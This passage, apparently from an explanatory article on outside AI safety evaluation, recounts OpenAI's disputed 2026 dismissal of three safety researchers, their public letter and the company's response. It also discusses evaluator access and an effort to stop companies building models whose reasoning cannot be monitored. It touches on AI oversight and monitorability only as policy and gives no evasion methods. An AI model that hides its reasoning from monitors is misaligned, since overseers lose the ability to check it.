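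These evaluators can do a lot about the gap that Delaney and colleagues found, because they can study unreleased models, including ones whose worst faults a company might prefer not to publicise. They can do much less about the other gap, because OpenAI's initial assessments concern models during training and internal use, and Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. An epidemiologist studying how ChatGPT affects teenagers would gain almost nothing from either arrangement.

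Companies also choose their evaluators and negotiate what they will study, so a question that interests neither side may still go unasked.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

Much outside work depends on employees who explain what the documents leave out. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation. Mikita Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

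Balesni's project is an example of safety work that no product group would commission. It concerns an agreement among AI companies not to build models that reason without writing down their steps. Such models may be more capable, so a company that gives them up alone risks falling behind. The agreement only makes sense if competitors join it, and negotiating it means talking to people outside the company.

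On 8 October the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules for these conversations. Korbak and colleagues said they had acted within the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during an unprecedented investigation.

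OpenAI gave a very different account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that preserving the ability to monitor models would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

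The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Wang said the company told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. By her account, it had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

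OpenAI was also looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to a news site and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear, which Korbak called a basic security practice. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't its only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt and all three researchers deny leaking anything.

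OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the messages that might have cleared the researchers may no longer exist. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and an employee who shared them could do real damage. But the dismissals could discourage work with outsiders even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest choice is to say less to evaluators.

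The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It didn't, and METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements in November. The terms for Apollo Research, another of the four, partly meet the request for clear rules. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This is clearer than what the three researchers described, but an employee worried about a risk the company has neglected would have to let the company know before explaining it to Apollo.
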